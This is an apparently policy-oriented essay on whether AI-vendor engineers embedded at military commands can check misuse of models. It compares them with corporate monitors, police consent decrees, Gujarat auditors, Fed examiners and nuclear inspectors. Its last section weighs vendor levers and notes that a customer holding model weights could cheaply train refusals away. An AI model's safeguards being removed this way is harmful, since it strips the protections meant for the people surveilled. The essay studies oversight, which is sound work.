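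Outside directors of a foreign-owned defence contractor must always have a security clearance. The contractor security rules allow such a company to do classified work if it keeps classified information from the owner. One way is to appoint American citizens to the board who have no previous ties to the company or the owner and who qualify for a clearance at the company's level. In a stricter version, American proxy holders vote the owner's shares, and the owner keeps a say only in a few major decisions, such as selling the business.

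The outside directors or proxy holders sit on a permanent security committee with the company's cleared officers. The committee must make sure that the company protects classified and export-controlled information, and that someone investigates violations and reports them to the government. Its members can question managers and examine security procedures, and as directors they can order changes. They need separate approval to see compartmented information, but the Pentagon has good reason to let them see what they need because they guard its secrets against a foreign owner.

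### Who has the state behind them

Monitors of companies are backed by the state's power, but embedded vendor staff would be checking the state itself. Under the terms available to read, a military command could refuse to show an OpenAI engineer a log without disobeying anyone.

Some monitors check public bodies. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Status Report for October 2025* (2025) comes from a monitor who checks whether Los Angeles is keeping a settlement over homelessness. The monitor has full access to the data behind the city's reports and verifies the figures before publication. But a federal court gave the monitor that access, so one part of the state was making another disclose its data. An AI company's staff have no such court order, and the deference that courts have shown the executive since *Egan* would weigh against a judge issuing one for a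 classified network.

Embedded engineers may notice a change in how a unit uses a tool long before a monitor on Raytheon's timetable would finish a first report.

| | Monitor appointed by a court (Apple, ZTE) | Monitor under a deferred prosecution agreement (HSBC, Raytheon) | Embedded vendor staff (OpenAI's readable terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The judge | The prosecutors; at Raytheon, from the company's candidates | The AI company, if the command will admit them |
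| Who pays | The company under review | The company under review | The AI company, which earns money from the customer under review |
| Right of access | A court order, within the limits of the mandate | A right in the agreement; Raytheon may have to justify refusals to prosecutors | None to prompts or logs; the command decides |
| Reporting line | The court, and in Apple's case the plaintiffs too | The prosecutors and, at Raytheon, the company's board | Company managers, if they have the clearance and a need to know |
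| Sanction for obstruction | Further court orders; after a breach of probation, a longer or wider monitorship | A longer term or revived charges | None stated |
| Publication | A public version of Apple's reports; some of ZTE's records under seal | Normally confidential | No public reports promised; details often classified |

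## Do monitors change how organisations behave?

Companies under a monitor break fewer laws while the monitor is on site and return to their old rate afterwards, according to the most thorough study so far. Research on American police departments, the closest comparison with a military command, also suggests that monitors improve behaviour, though less convincingly. In both cases the monitors were backed by a court or prosecutors, so the results probably overstate what embedded vendor staff could achieve.

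### Years without a measure

The US Justice Department used monitors for years without checking whether they worked. GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009) identified 152 deferred and non-prosecution agreements made since 1993. Prosecutors usually file no charges under a non-prosecution agreement, so no judge has to approve the deal. The department said it wanted both kinds of agreement to reform companies, but it had no measure of whether they did.

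GAO suggested tracking repeat offences. Officials pointed out that someone would have to decide what counts as a repeat. For example, a company that settles a commodities case and later pays a bribe abroad has broken a different law, and a single employee of a large multinational may be responsible. They also said the department had neither the staff nor the mission to watch a company after its agreement ended.

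GAO's other suggestion was to record whether companies met the terms of their agreements. That is easier, but the prosecutors who negotiated an agreement also decide whether the company has kept it. GAO knew of only one company that prosecutors had charged for a breach and two whose agreements they had extended. A senior official took the small number of breaches as a sign that companies had reformed, but the number would also be small if nobody checked carefully. Of 12 judges who had handled deferred prosecution agreements, ten heard nothing from the monitor, and ten dismissed the charges after being told the company had complied, without assessing this independently.

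### Fewer violations until the monitor leaves

The department agreed in 2009 to develop measures, but the first direct test of monitors came in 2023, from the accounting researchers Gallo, Lynch and Tomy. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* covers 193 agreements that companies listed on American stock exchanges made between 2001 and 2019, 59 of which required a monitor. The researchers counted each company's violations of all kinds, including fraud, bribery, pollution and breaches of employment law, and compared how the counts changed over the same period at companies with and without monitors. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between the two groups and any general trend that affects both.

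Companies with a monitor on site committed 18 to 25 percent fewer violations than those without one. The researchers estimated the difference at 8 to 12 violations, compared with an average of 46 per company in the sample over the whole period. After the monitors left, violations rose back to their level before the agreement.

All 193 companies were under an agreement, so the threat of prosecution alone does not explain the gap. But prosecutors required monitors more often when the offence was severe, and agreements with monitors more often demanded changes to the board. Gallo and colleagues therefore matched companies on the terms and even the wording of their agreements, and found much the same result. The department used monitors widely under President Obama, cut back in President Trump's first term and returned to them in 2021. This helped the comparison because whether similar companies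 got a monitor depended partly on who was in office.

Regulators might also be more lenient with a company that already has a monitor, which would make its record look better than its conduct. The researchers checked for this and found no drop in Environmental Protection Agency inspections while a monitor was in place. This suggests that the agency did not relax its scrutiny of pollution, but it can't rule out leniency by other regulators.

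They attribute the improvement to monitors changing what senior managers treat as acceptable. They measured this by analysing how executives talked about ethics and compliance when answering questions on earnings calls. The language improved during the monitorship, but the improvement faded afterwards, as did the reduction in violations. Executives can learn to say the right things to investors, though, so this is weaker evidence than the count of violations.

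The changes in language lasted longer when the monitor had done a similar job before or stayed longer. Companies may have been glad when most monitors left. The researchers estimate that a monitor costs about 2 percent of a company's net income. Monitored companies also produced fewer patents, and the decline continued after the monitor left.

In *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Veronica Root Martinez, a legal scholar who has argued for clearer rules on monitorships, describes the empirical research on them as limited. She gives Volkswagen's monitorship after its diesel-emissions fraud as the leading example of one that aimed to change a company's culture as well as its procedures. The research is least clear on whether such changes last.

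### The argument over publishing reports

Outsiders have to count violations because they can seldom read what the monitors found. Most monitors' reports are kept secret or heavily redacted, mainly to protect trade secrets. Employees may also speak more freely to a monitor who won't publish what they say. But without the reports, investors and the public have no good way to learn whether a company has reformed or whether prosecutors are being too lenient.

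Seven of the 20 company representatives and three of the 11 monitors GAO interviewed saw some advantage in giving judges a larger role, but none of the prosecutors did. One reason for wanting this was that reports filed in court could then become public. Prosecutors had the most to lose from publication, because if a report showed slow progress, people would ask why they had not acted.

HSBC's report stayed sealed, but Apple's monitor published a version of his findings, so partial publication is possible. The public version would help researchers most if it included figures, such as how many transactions the monitor tested and how many failed. Researchers could then study whether a company's controls had improved without waiting for another regulator to catch the company in a violation.

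### Fewer and cheaper monitors since 2025

The Justice Department has since become more reluctant to appoint monitors. Galeotti (2025), then head of the department's Criminal Division, set out the new policy on 12 May 2025 in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*. Prosecutors should require a monitor only when they cannot expect a company to build an effective compliance programme, or prevent a repeat of the misconduct, without outside oversight (Mondaq). Any monitorship must be "narrowly tailored" (quoted in Foley, *DOJ Criminal Division Updates (Part 1)*). The department also began reviewing every existing monitorship to decide whether it was still necessary.

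The memorandum also limits monitors' costs and budgets and requires regular meetings between the company, the monitor and the prosecutors, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025). The meetings are sensible, since companies complained to GAO in 2009 about monitors' fees and the scope of their work, and Apple's quarrel with Bromwich might have been shorter if the two sides had had to meet every month. The budget limits are riskier. A monitor with a tight budget may have to finish early or test fewer transactions, and the longer monitorships in Gallo and colleagues' sample had more lasting effects.

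Seventeen days after the memorandum, the department signed an agreement with Boeing that replaced a planned monitor with a consultant of the company's choosing.

### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the aviation regulator about changes to the plane's flight-control software. Prosecutors suspended the charge the same day under a deferred prosecution agreement.

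Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement had no independent monitor. One stated reason was that the wrongdoing was "neither pervasive across the organization" nor the work of many employees, as quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter. Columbia law professor John Coffee called the agreement one of the worst he had seen and said he had found no such statement in any other. He also doubted that prosecutors could know this, because he saw no sign that an independent law firm had investigated.

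In early 2024 a door-sized panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Claims Journal's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025) reports that this happened two days before the criminal charge against Boeing was due to be dropped, and that investigators then found lax controls in the company's factories. In May prosecutors told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" a programme to prevent and detect fraud.

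Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and accept three years of probation under an independent monitor. Reed O'Connor, the federal judge in Texas handling the case, rejected the deal in December 2024. He objected that it reduced his role in ensuring Boeing complied. He also objected to a term that, according to *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas), required the parties to consider race when choosing the monitor.

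Judge O'Connor had wanted firmer control of the monitor, but the non-prosecution agreement of 29 May 2025 did not include one. Boeing instead agreed to pay or invest $1.1 billion and to hire its own compliance consultant (Fortune (2025)). Charges were already pending, so prosecutors needed O'Connor's permission to drop them. He gave it in November 2025, although he agreed with the victims' families that the new deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public" (quoted by a lawyer for the families in Reason (2025)).

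The families appealed to the Fifth Circuit and lost. On 31 March, the court held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that it had no power to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, on 22 May the court refused to rehear the case, and its ruling took effect on 18 June.

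A monitor might well have made a difference at Boeing between 2021 and 2024. Boeing's breach was its failure to properly build a compliance programme, which is what a monitor checks. If the monitor had followed the same timetable as Raytheon's, the first report would have come within about nine months, whereas prosecutors took more than three years to declare the breach. A monitor is less likely to have prevented the blowout, because a specialist in fraud controls would have had little reason to check how workers fitted a panel. Boeing is also only one case, and HSBC's managers obstructed an internal review even though the bank had a monitor.

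### Police departments under a court's eye

Police departments resemble a military command more than Boeing does, because they are public bodies whose members are armed and can lawfully use force. Since 1994 the Justice Department has been able to sue a department that shows a pattern of violating people's rights. After an investigation, it may send recommendations, which the department can ignore, or negotiate a consent decree, a settlement that a judge can enforce. The judge often but not always appoints a monitor to oversee the decree, so researchers can compare decrees with and without one.

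In *The Evaluation Of Policy Measures To Reduce Police Use Of Force*, Goh (2020) made that comparison for killings by police. Her data covered more than 900 departments, 36 of which had experienced some form of federal intervention, from 2000 to 2016. Official figures miss about half of these deaths, so she used Fatal Encounters, an independent database built from press reports, public records and volunteers' research. Like Gallo and colleagues, she compared changes over time in departments with and without each kind of intervention.

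| Federal intervention | Change in deaths |
|---|---|
| Investigation | 27% fewer |
| Letter of recommendations | 85% more |
| Consent decree without a court-appointed monitor | No significant change |
| Court-appointed monitor | 29% fewer |

These figures suggest that a monitor adds something a written agreement lacks. Goh thinks police may have seen the letters as a mild punishment and carried on as before. That could explain why deaths did not fall, but it less easily explains why they nearly doubled. With so few departments in the treated group, a few bad years could account for much of the increase.

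The finding on monitors is also fragile. Lehman (2023), in *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?*, points out that New York's police had a monitor but no consent decree, and that excluding New York leaves the estimate about the same size but no longer statistically significant. Deaths also appear to have been falling in some departments before the monitor arrived. Lehman works for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank whose report is sceptical of consent decrees, but these criticisms are fair. The 29 percent figure is a reason to think that monitors help, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much.

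Powell, Meitl and Worrall (2017), in *Police consent decrees and section 1983 civil rights litigation*, looked instead at lawsuits under Section 1983, the federal law that lets people sue officials for violating their constitutional rights. The study covered 23 places that came under consent decrees at different times, and used those still waiting for a decree as the comparison group. This is a good design because every department in the study was troubled enough to end up with a decree. Lawsuits fell by 23 to 43 percent, depending on the statistical model. Among only the departments that had completed their decrees by 2008, the fall was similar but no longer statistically significant. According to a summary from the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the benefit may not last.

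Results vary widely between cities. According to Lehman, earlier case studies found improvement in Cincinnati and Los Angeles but little change in Washington and in Prince George's County, Maryland. In Pittsburgh, complaints and use of force rose after the decree ended.

Lehman's own study of Chicago is the most pessimistic. The city's consent decree took effect in 2019 with a monitoring team. Killings by police had already dropped sharply from about 2015, after protests over the shooting of the teenager Laquan McDonald, and did not fall further after the decree. Reports of force went down from 381 a month to 337, but the pandemic had also reduced police activity. By mid-2022 the monitoring team had found the police in preliminary compliance with 279 of the decree's 503 paragraphs and in full compliance with 23. Most of this progress was in writing the required policies, with little visible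 effect on policing. However, Lehman has no comparison group, so he can't show what would have happened without the decree.

Politics affects these monitors too, though a judge can delay the end of a decree. In April 2025 President Trump gave the Justice Department 60 days to review all police consent decrees (Sahan Journal). The next month the department dropped its agreements with Louisville and Minneapolis, along with several investigations, according to NU Political Review's *When Oversight Ends* (2025). PORAC's *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026), from a California police officers' association that wants to limit such decrees, reports that Seattle's ended in September 2025 after 13 years and New Orleans' in November after 12. In February 2026 Cleveland and the Justice Department jointly asked to end the city's decree, but the judge had not yet agreed when the association published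 its report in March. By contrast, prosecutors seldom need anyone else's approval to end a corporate monitorship early.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

Monitors usually arrive when an organisation is at its worst, a point from which it would tend to improve anyway. Suppose a city's police kill between 7 and 13 people a year, 10 on average, and federal investigators step in after a year with 13 deaths. Even if nobody changes anything, the next year will have 10 deaths on average, a fall of 23 percent. Comparing the city with others doesn't solve this unless they have also just had an unusually bad year. This effect could explain part of the drop that Goh found after investigations, and perhaps part of the drop after monitors arrived.

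A monitor's effect is also hard to isolate because reforms arrive together. A police department under a decree may get a new chief, new training, body cameras and a monitor within a couple of years, while protesters and journalists watch it more closely than before. Ideally, a researcher would choose at random which organisations get a monitor, as economists did with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Nobody appears to have done this with court-appointed monitors, and few judges would assign them by lottery.

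Better oversight can make the figures look worse. Weekly complaints against Chicago's police rose after the decree, from between 80 and 90 to just over 100. Lehman thinks the agency that receives complaints may simply have become better at recording them. An AI company that improved its logs on a military network should likewise expect reported misuse to rise in the first few months, and an executive might conclude that the engineers were failing.

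Researchers also need figures that don't come from the organisation under review. *Do Consent Decrees Reduce the Use of Force?* notes that earlier evaluations relied on the police's own reports, and uses hospital admissions as a check. Goh could use press reports of deaths. A search through Americans' phone records causes no deaths or injuries for the press or hospitals to record, and the person searched may never find out.

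### Without a court behind them

A letter of recommendations is the closest thing in this research to what an OpenAI engineer can offer a command. She can explain why a search looks wrong and suggest a safer way to do the work, and the unit can ignore her advice. The 85 percent increase after such letters is too uncertain to suggest that her advice would do harm. But neither the letters nor the consent decrees without monitors give any reason to expect that advice or written limits will be enough on their own.

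An embedded engineer's presence might still deter some misuse, since Gallo and colleagues found that companies behaved better while a monitor was on site. Those companies knew that the monitor reported to prosecutors who could revive the charges. A government analyst who knows that the engineer reports to a company hoping for another contract has less to fear. He might worry more if he believed that she could and would report misuse to the command's lawyer or the inspector general.

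Corporate monitors also seem to work partly by changing what senior managers care about, and they can usually approach those managers directly. An engineer mostly deals with the analysts and officers who use her tool. She could influence how one unit handles location files, which might help a lot if the unit is being careless rather than misusing them deliberately. But she is unlikely to change what a combatant commander cares about, and judging by the monitors' record, the unit may return to its old habits after she moves to another project.

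Measuring the effect of embedded engineers would involve the opposite selection problem from measuring the effect of monitors. Courts send monitors to organisations that have behaved badly, but commands with something to hide can refuse an engineer. Commands that accept engineers may therefore have less misuse even if the engineers have no effect. Comparing each command before and after its first engineer arrived, with commands still waiting for one as the control group, would remove much of this bias. Powell and colleagues did the equivalent with public court filings, but a researcher studying engineers would need the Pentagon's logs.

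## Does working beside the people they check weaken overseers?

A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat found that auditors told the truth far more often once the factories they inspected stopped choosing and paying them. This evidence is firmer than anything in the research on court-appointed monitors. The evidence that daily contact by itself makes overseers lenient is weaker. It comes from bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and aircraft engineers, and consists mostly of interviews, recordings and their agencies' precautions. Embedded vendor staff have both problems, because their employer earns money from the customer and they work with the customer's people every day.

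### Four routes to capture

Capture is an overseer's drift towards the interests or outlook of the people overseen. David Beim, a finance professor and former investment banker who had studied the Federal Reserve Bank of New York from the inside, told senators that "regulatory capture" has two meanings (*Testimony of David O. Beim*, 2014). In what he calls the strong form, a regulator gives companies something they want, such as protection from competitors. In the weak form, the rules burden the companies, but the regulator does not enforce them strictly. An engineer at a military command is more at risk of the weak form. She is unlikely to rewrite OpenAI's contract to suit the unit, but she might let a questionable search pass.

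An overseer can drift for at least four reasons:

- Pay. The people she checks pay her or her employer, and can take their business elsewhere after a bad report.
- Career prospects. Her promotion or her next job depends on people who would rather not hear about a problem. They may be her own bosses.
- Information. She needs the people she checks to explain what they are doing, and they explain more to someone they get on with.
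- Shared purpose. She works towards the same goal as they do, and their shortcuts begin to look reasonable to her.

A remedy for one of these may do nothing about the others. For example, an engineer whose salary was independent would still need the analysts to tell her what a file is for.

### Factory auditors in Gujarat

A 1996 court order requires heavily polluting plants in Gujarat to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its audit firm. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons to measure the pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, which was less than the measurements should have cost, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

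Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of these, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
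- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced and repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees an audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with the plants' actual pollution. Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The new rules cut this share by about 80 percent, to around 5 percent.

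The figures for particulates, the soot and dust from boilers, show how the auditors had been cheating. The table gives the share of readings that fell just below the legal limit (75 to 100 percent of it).

| | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking too good. They did this much less under the new rules, where someone other than the plant chose and paid them and checked their work, but they did not stop. Firms that audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the result.

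About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted modestly less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings in the comparison group, and capping those lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Plants had reason to care about an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment.

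Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped on its own. The researchers also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether working closely with the people they check weakens auditors, because these auditors spent only about three days a year at a plant. Money was enough to corrupt their reports without daily contact. The rules already barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, but this did not prevent the corruption.

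### Bank examiners on the Fed's payroll

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, stations its own examiners inside the largest banks. The banks neither choose nor pay them, so if overseers were captured only through pay, these examiners should have stayed independent.

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the New York Fed, asked Beim to find out why it had not seen the financial crisis coming. Beim worked with eight of its senior vice presidents and could ask anyone anything. He found that officers were afraid to contradict their superiors and that the organisation deferred too much to the banks it supervised. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim found timidity, which is the weak form of capture, but no evidence that the New York Fed was putting the banks' interests ahead of the public's.

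Beim blames examiners' career prospects and their reliance on bankers for information. Examiners get ahead by agreeing with their bosses, and he believes that the bright ones all have some hope of a better-paid job at a bank. Banks must hand over the data that the Fed requests, but the data don't show what a bank is trying to do. Around 1980, when Beim was a banker, he spent several hours explaining swaps, then a new kind of financial contract, to a visiting team from the New York Fed, who left with only an elementary understanding. Examiners need bankers to talk to them, and Beim thinks a confrontational examiner gets only the facts.

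In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in bank compliance, and placed her inside Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and the news organisation ProPublica and a radio programme reported on the recordings together. In January 2012 Goldman told the examiners about a deal that would help the Spanish bank Santander meet a capital target early. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team at Goldman, privately called the deal "legal but shady". After the team questioned Goldman's executives, another examiner worried that they had pushed too hard. He wanted to assure the bank that their questions were not a criticism, so that it would keep telling them about such deals. Goldman already had a legal duty to answer the Fed's questions, but the examiner still thought the Fed needed its goodwill.

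Segarra's main task was to judge whether Goldman had a company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she concluded that it did not. Silva had found a section on conflicts in Goldman's code of conduct, but two compliance experts told ProPublica that the code fell short of the Fed's own guidance. Silva and his deputy spent about 40 minutes trying to talk Segarra out of her finding, although she had said that her superiors could overrule it once she had submitted it. A week later Silva fired her, seven months after she had started. The New York Fed says it dismissed her purely for her performance, and some colleagues found her abrasive. A judge threw out her lawsuit without ruling on the merits.

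The case was more complicated than a bank controlling its regulator. Silva had wanted to be tough about the Santander deal, but the New York Fed's own general counsel had held him back. The pressure on Segarra came from her employer, and the recordings do not show Goldman asking for it. She had applied for jobs at Goldman (three times by the bank's count, four by hers), and this evidently did not make her lenient, so career hopes do not determine how an examiner will act. But an organisation can remove the people who resist, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a team's objectors had been removed or had stopped objecting.

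Dudley defended the New York Fed at a 2014 hearing, printed as the Senate Banking Committee's *Regulatory Capture* (2015). He said that examiners move to another institution after three to five years and that speaking up now counts in their annual performance reviews. If the supervisor who saw capture within three weeks was right, examiners can be captured long before they move. Dudley also said that the Fed was making more use of reviews that cover many banks at once. These reviews seem more promising because they bring in examiners who have not spent the year with the bank.

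### Nuclear inspectors and the ten-year limit

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power in the United States, keeps two resident inspectors at each operating plant. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) calls them the agency's "eyes and ears". The NRC employs them, so the plant does not control their pay.

The NRC still treats resident inspectors' closeness to the plant as something managers must watch. Its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* says an inspector should show neither partiality nor antagonism towards the plant or its employees. Every resident spends at least a week a year inspecting somewhere else. A manager talks to the residents several times a week, watches each of them at work once a year where practicable, and records a judgement of their objectivity in the annual review. Managers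 are supposed to ask whether the inspector independently verifies what the plant's staff say. They also ask the staff how the inspector treats them. That could expose a bully, but it also gives staff a way to complain about an inspector who is merely strict.

The NRC has loosened its limit on how long a resident may stay at a plant. The limit was seven years in its 2013 policy (NRC, 2013). In September 2025 the commission approved a limit of ten years because it was still struggling to fill the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). The NRC is also giving residents more targeted inspections to do, so it can send fewer and smaller teams from its regional offices. Both changes may be sensible ways to use scarce inspectors, but they leave more of the checking to people who have known the plant's staff for years.

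The NRC has long used resident inspectors and evidently believes that they can lose their objectivity, though its rules do not show how often this happens. The rules also show that rotating inspectors makes it harder to keep posts filled, and an AI company would have the same difficulty. Getting a replacement a security clearance is slow, so a company with one cleared engineer at a command has a strong reason to leave her there.

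### Boeing employees with a regulator's powers

Some Boeing employees certify aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They resemble embedded vendor staff more closely than the bank examiners or nuclear inspectors do, because their employer has a commercial interest in the outcome. The FAA has delegated its powers to Boeing under the current system since 2009, and the employees can use them to make decisions against Boeing's interests.

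After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 that strengthened the FAA's oversight of these employees and ordered a review by outside experts. Boeing reorganised the management of their unit in 2021 and 2022. The experts held more than 250 interviews and read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents. They concluded in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* (February 2024) that the reorganisation had left managers with fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate, but that managers could still do so through salaries and furlough rankings.

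Some members of the unit said managers treated them differently or reassigned them, according to 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* (2024). Others told the panel they had not received an expected raise after bringing up a safety concern, and contractors in the unit felt they had to report positively, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. A statement from the Senate Commerce Committee called the continuing interference "unacceptable". The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

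Interviews cannot establish why someone missed a raise, and Boeing says it strictly prohibits retaliation. The panel was not asked to investigate particular accidents, so its report does not show how often fear of retaliation changed a decision about an aircraft. But an employee who believes that a bad report will cost her money may keep quiet even if she is wrong. The reform in Gujarat took control of the auditor's pay away from the factory, but Boeing kept control of pay under its own reform, and the panel found that pay was still a problem.

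These employees also have much more authority than an OpenAI engineer. A federal regulator has delegated powers to them, and Congress has passed legislation to protect their independence. Even so, the panel found that both Boeing and the FAA had overruled some of the employees' findings.

### The same pressures on an embedded engineer

The command does not pay OpenAI's engineer, but OpenAI needs the Pentagon's business. The people who took the readings in Gujarat were in a similar position, since they worked not for the factories but for audit firms that needed the factories' business.

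The comparison is unfair to OpenAI in one respect. A factory bought only a report from an audit firm, so a firm willing to write a lenient one had an advantage. The Pentagon is buying a model that works, and is unlikely to choose a supplier because its engineers are lenient. OpenAI would also suffer if the public learned that its model had been used for mass surveillance, although secrecy makes the public less likely to find out.

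The table separates what OpenAI's adverts and the readable contract terms establish from what the other overseers' experience suggests.

| Route | Known about embedded staff | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | The Pentagon pays OpenAI and can turn to its competitors | OpenAI would rather its engineers did not put a renewal at risk |
| Career prospects | OpenAI judges delivery partly by adoption and time saved | An engineer whose objections reduce use of the tool will look less successful |
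| Information | No readable term lets her see prompts or logs | She will avoid questions that might make the unit less open with her |
| Shared purpose | Her stated job is to help the unit use the model | After some months she will see the unit's work much as the unit does |

The inference about information is probably the most reliable. Fed examiners had a legal right to a bank's data and still worried about losing the bank's goodwill. The engineer with the Ohio searches had no such right, so she would depend on goodwill even more.

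A tool's success can also make it harder to oversee. Senator Sherrod Brown told the Senate Banking Committee's hearing that a Fed supervisor had said of a bank earning four to five billion dollars a quarter that "it is very hard to challenge." A tool that saves a command thousands of hours could be hard to challenge for the same reason. If analysts like it because it lets them search phone records quickly, and the engineer limits those searches, OpenAI's figures will show the fall in use but not the misuse she prevented, and she will have to explain the fall to her manager.

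Shared purpose has the least evidence behind it. Beim attributed some of the examiners' deference to their wish to stay on good terms with people they saw every day, and that wish is likely to be stronger in a war. An engineer who has stayed up all night helping officers find a delayed shipment will tend to assume that they have a good reason for loading an odd file. Nobody has measured this tendency in vendor staff. The assumption would be hard to give up, partly because it would nearly always be correct.

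For examiners and inspectors, capture means drifting away from the job they were hired to do. An embedded engineer could do her job faithfully and never object to anything, because OpenAI hired her to make the unit's work go well.

### What closeness and conviction can offset

An overseer who stays away from the people she checks may understand very little of their work. The Fed officials who came to learn about swaps were independent of Beim's bank but could not have judged what it was doing. Segarra's finding about Goldman was based on at least 15 meetings and hundreds of documents, more evidence than an occasional visitor could easily have gathered. The NRC keeps inspectors at every plant despite its worries about their objectivity, presumably because it learns more by having them there.

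Closeness matters even more in overseeing a model than in inspecting a factory. The repeat readings in Gujarat worked because a second team could measure the same chimney with the same instrument, but no instrument can measure the purpose of a search. An outsider reviewing one of the engineer's decisions would first have to learn what the tool was for, who the smugglers were and why the unit wanted the file, and would have to learn most of this from the unit.

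Strong convictions might also protect an engineer from capture, and many people at AI companies have them. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that grew into today's Maven platform, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, supporting Anthropic's refusal to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The OpenAI signatories took a public position on a customer their company was trying to win.

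These letters show that staff will sometimes object even when it hurts their employer, but they are weak evidence about embedded engineers. People who sign a letter act together on facts everyone can discuss, while an engineer at a command would have to object alone, about something she isn't allowed to describe to most of her colleagues. The signatories are also among the people least likely to apply for her job. Many of the cleared candidates OpenAI looks for will have come from the military, the intelligence agencies or their contractors. That background need not make them lax, since a former intelligence officer may know the surveillance rules better than a researcher in San Francisco and may be angrier to see someone break them.

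A company's conviction can also weaken. Google gave up Maven under pressure from its staff, but by May 2026 it had signed an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

An engineer with strong views could also err by being too antagonistic. The NRC warns its inspectors against antagonism as well as partiality, and a unit would soon stop listening to someone who treated every search as a violation. Segarra's manager told her to be less conclusory and more "relational". That may have been good advice for getting people to listen, even though Beim had found that the New York Fed's habit of seeking consensus weakened its examiners' findings.

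Segarra stood by her finding, and the public knows about it largely because she took a small recorder into her meetings. An engineer who recorded meetings in a classified operations centre would probably be committing a crime.

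## Can a vendor stop a use it objects to, and should it be able to?

A vendor can stop a use quickly if it runs the computers its customer relies on. Microsoft ran them for an Israeli intelligence unit and cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services in September 2025. If the model runs on a classified network that the vendor cannot reach, the vendor's strongest move is to refuse the contract. Anthropic refused in February 2026, and the Pentagon responded with a supply-chain-risk designation, which excludes a supplier's products on security grounds. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether the Pentagon could do that.

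### Six levers

Suppose OpenAI's leaders learn of the search for protesters and want to stop it. They have six ways to try, and most are less effective when the model runs on a network the company cannot access.

| Lever | If the vendor runs the service | If the vendor cannot reach the network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Stops a request the model recognises | Still works, until the customer changes the model |
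| Classifier block | Stops a request, and the vendor can improve the rules | Works only as delivered, if the customer leaves it on |
| Withheld update | The vendor decides which version runs | Still works, but the old version keeps running |
| Withdrawn staff | Slows repairs and new tools | Still works, and may hurt more because nobody can help remotely |
| Suspended service | Takes effect at once, account by account | Lost, unless the host agrees to do it |
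| Ended contract | The vendor can switch off the service as well | The legal right remains, but someone else has to remove the model |

Training a model to refuse certain uses is the only way a vendor can stop them without anyone's cooperation at the moment of use. But the model can refuse only what it recognises, and a request to list the phones near a certain location looks harmless. A customer who holds the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, could also train the refusals away, as researchers have done cheaply with openly published models. The contract can forbid this, but the vendor would have trouble detecting it.

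Refusals and classifiers can in principle block one search without disrupting the rest of the unit's work. Withholding an update or withdrawing an engineer also hinders the analysts who are using the model as intended, to trace smugglers, and may take months to have any effect. Anthropic told the California court that a deployed copy of Claude does not degrade on its own, so a unit could keep using it long after the company stopped sending new versions.

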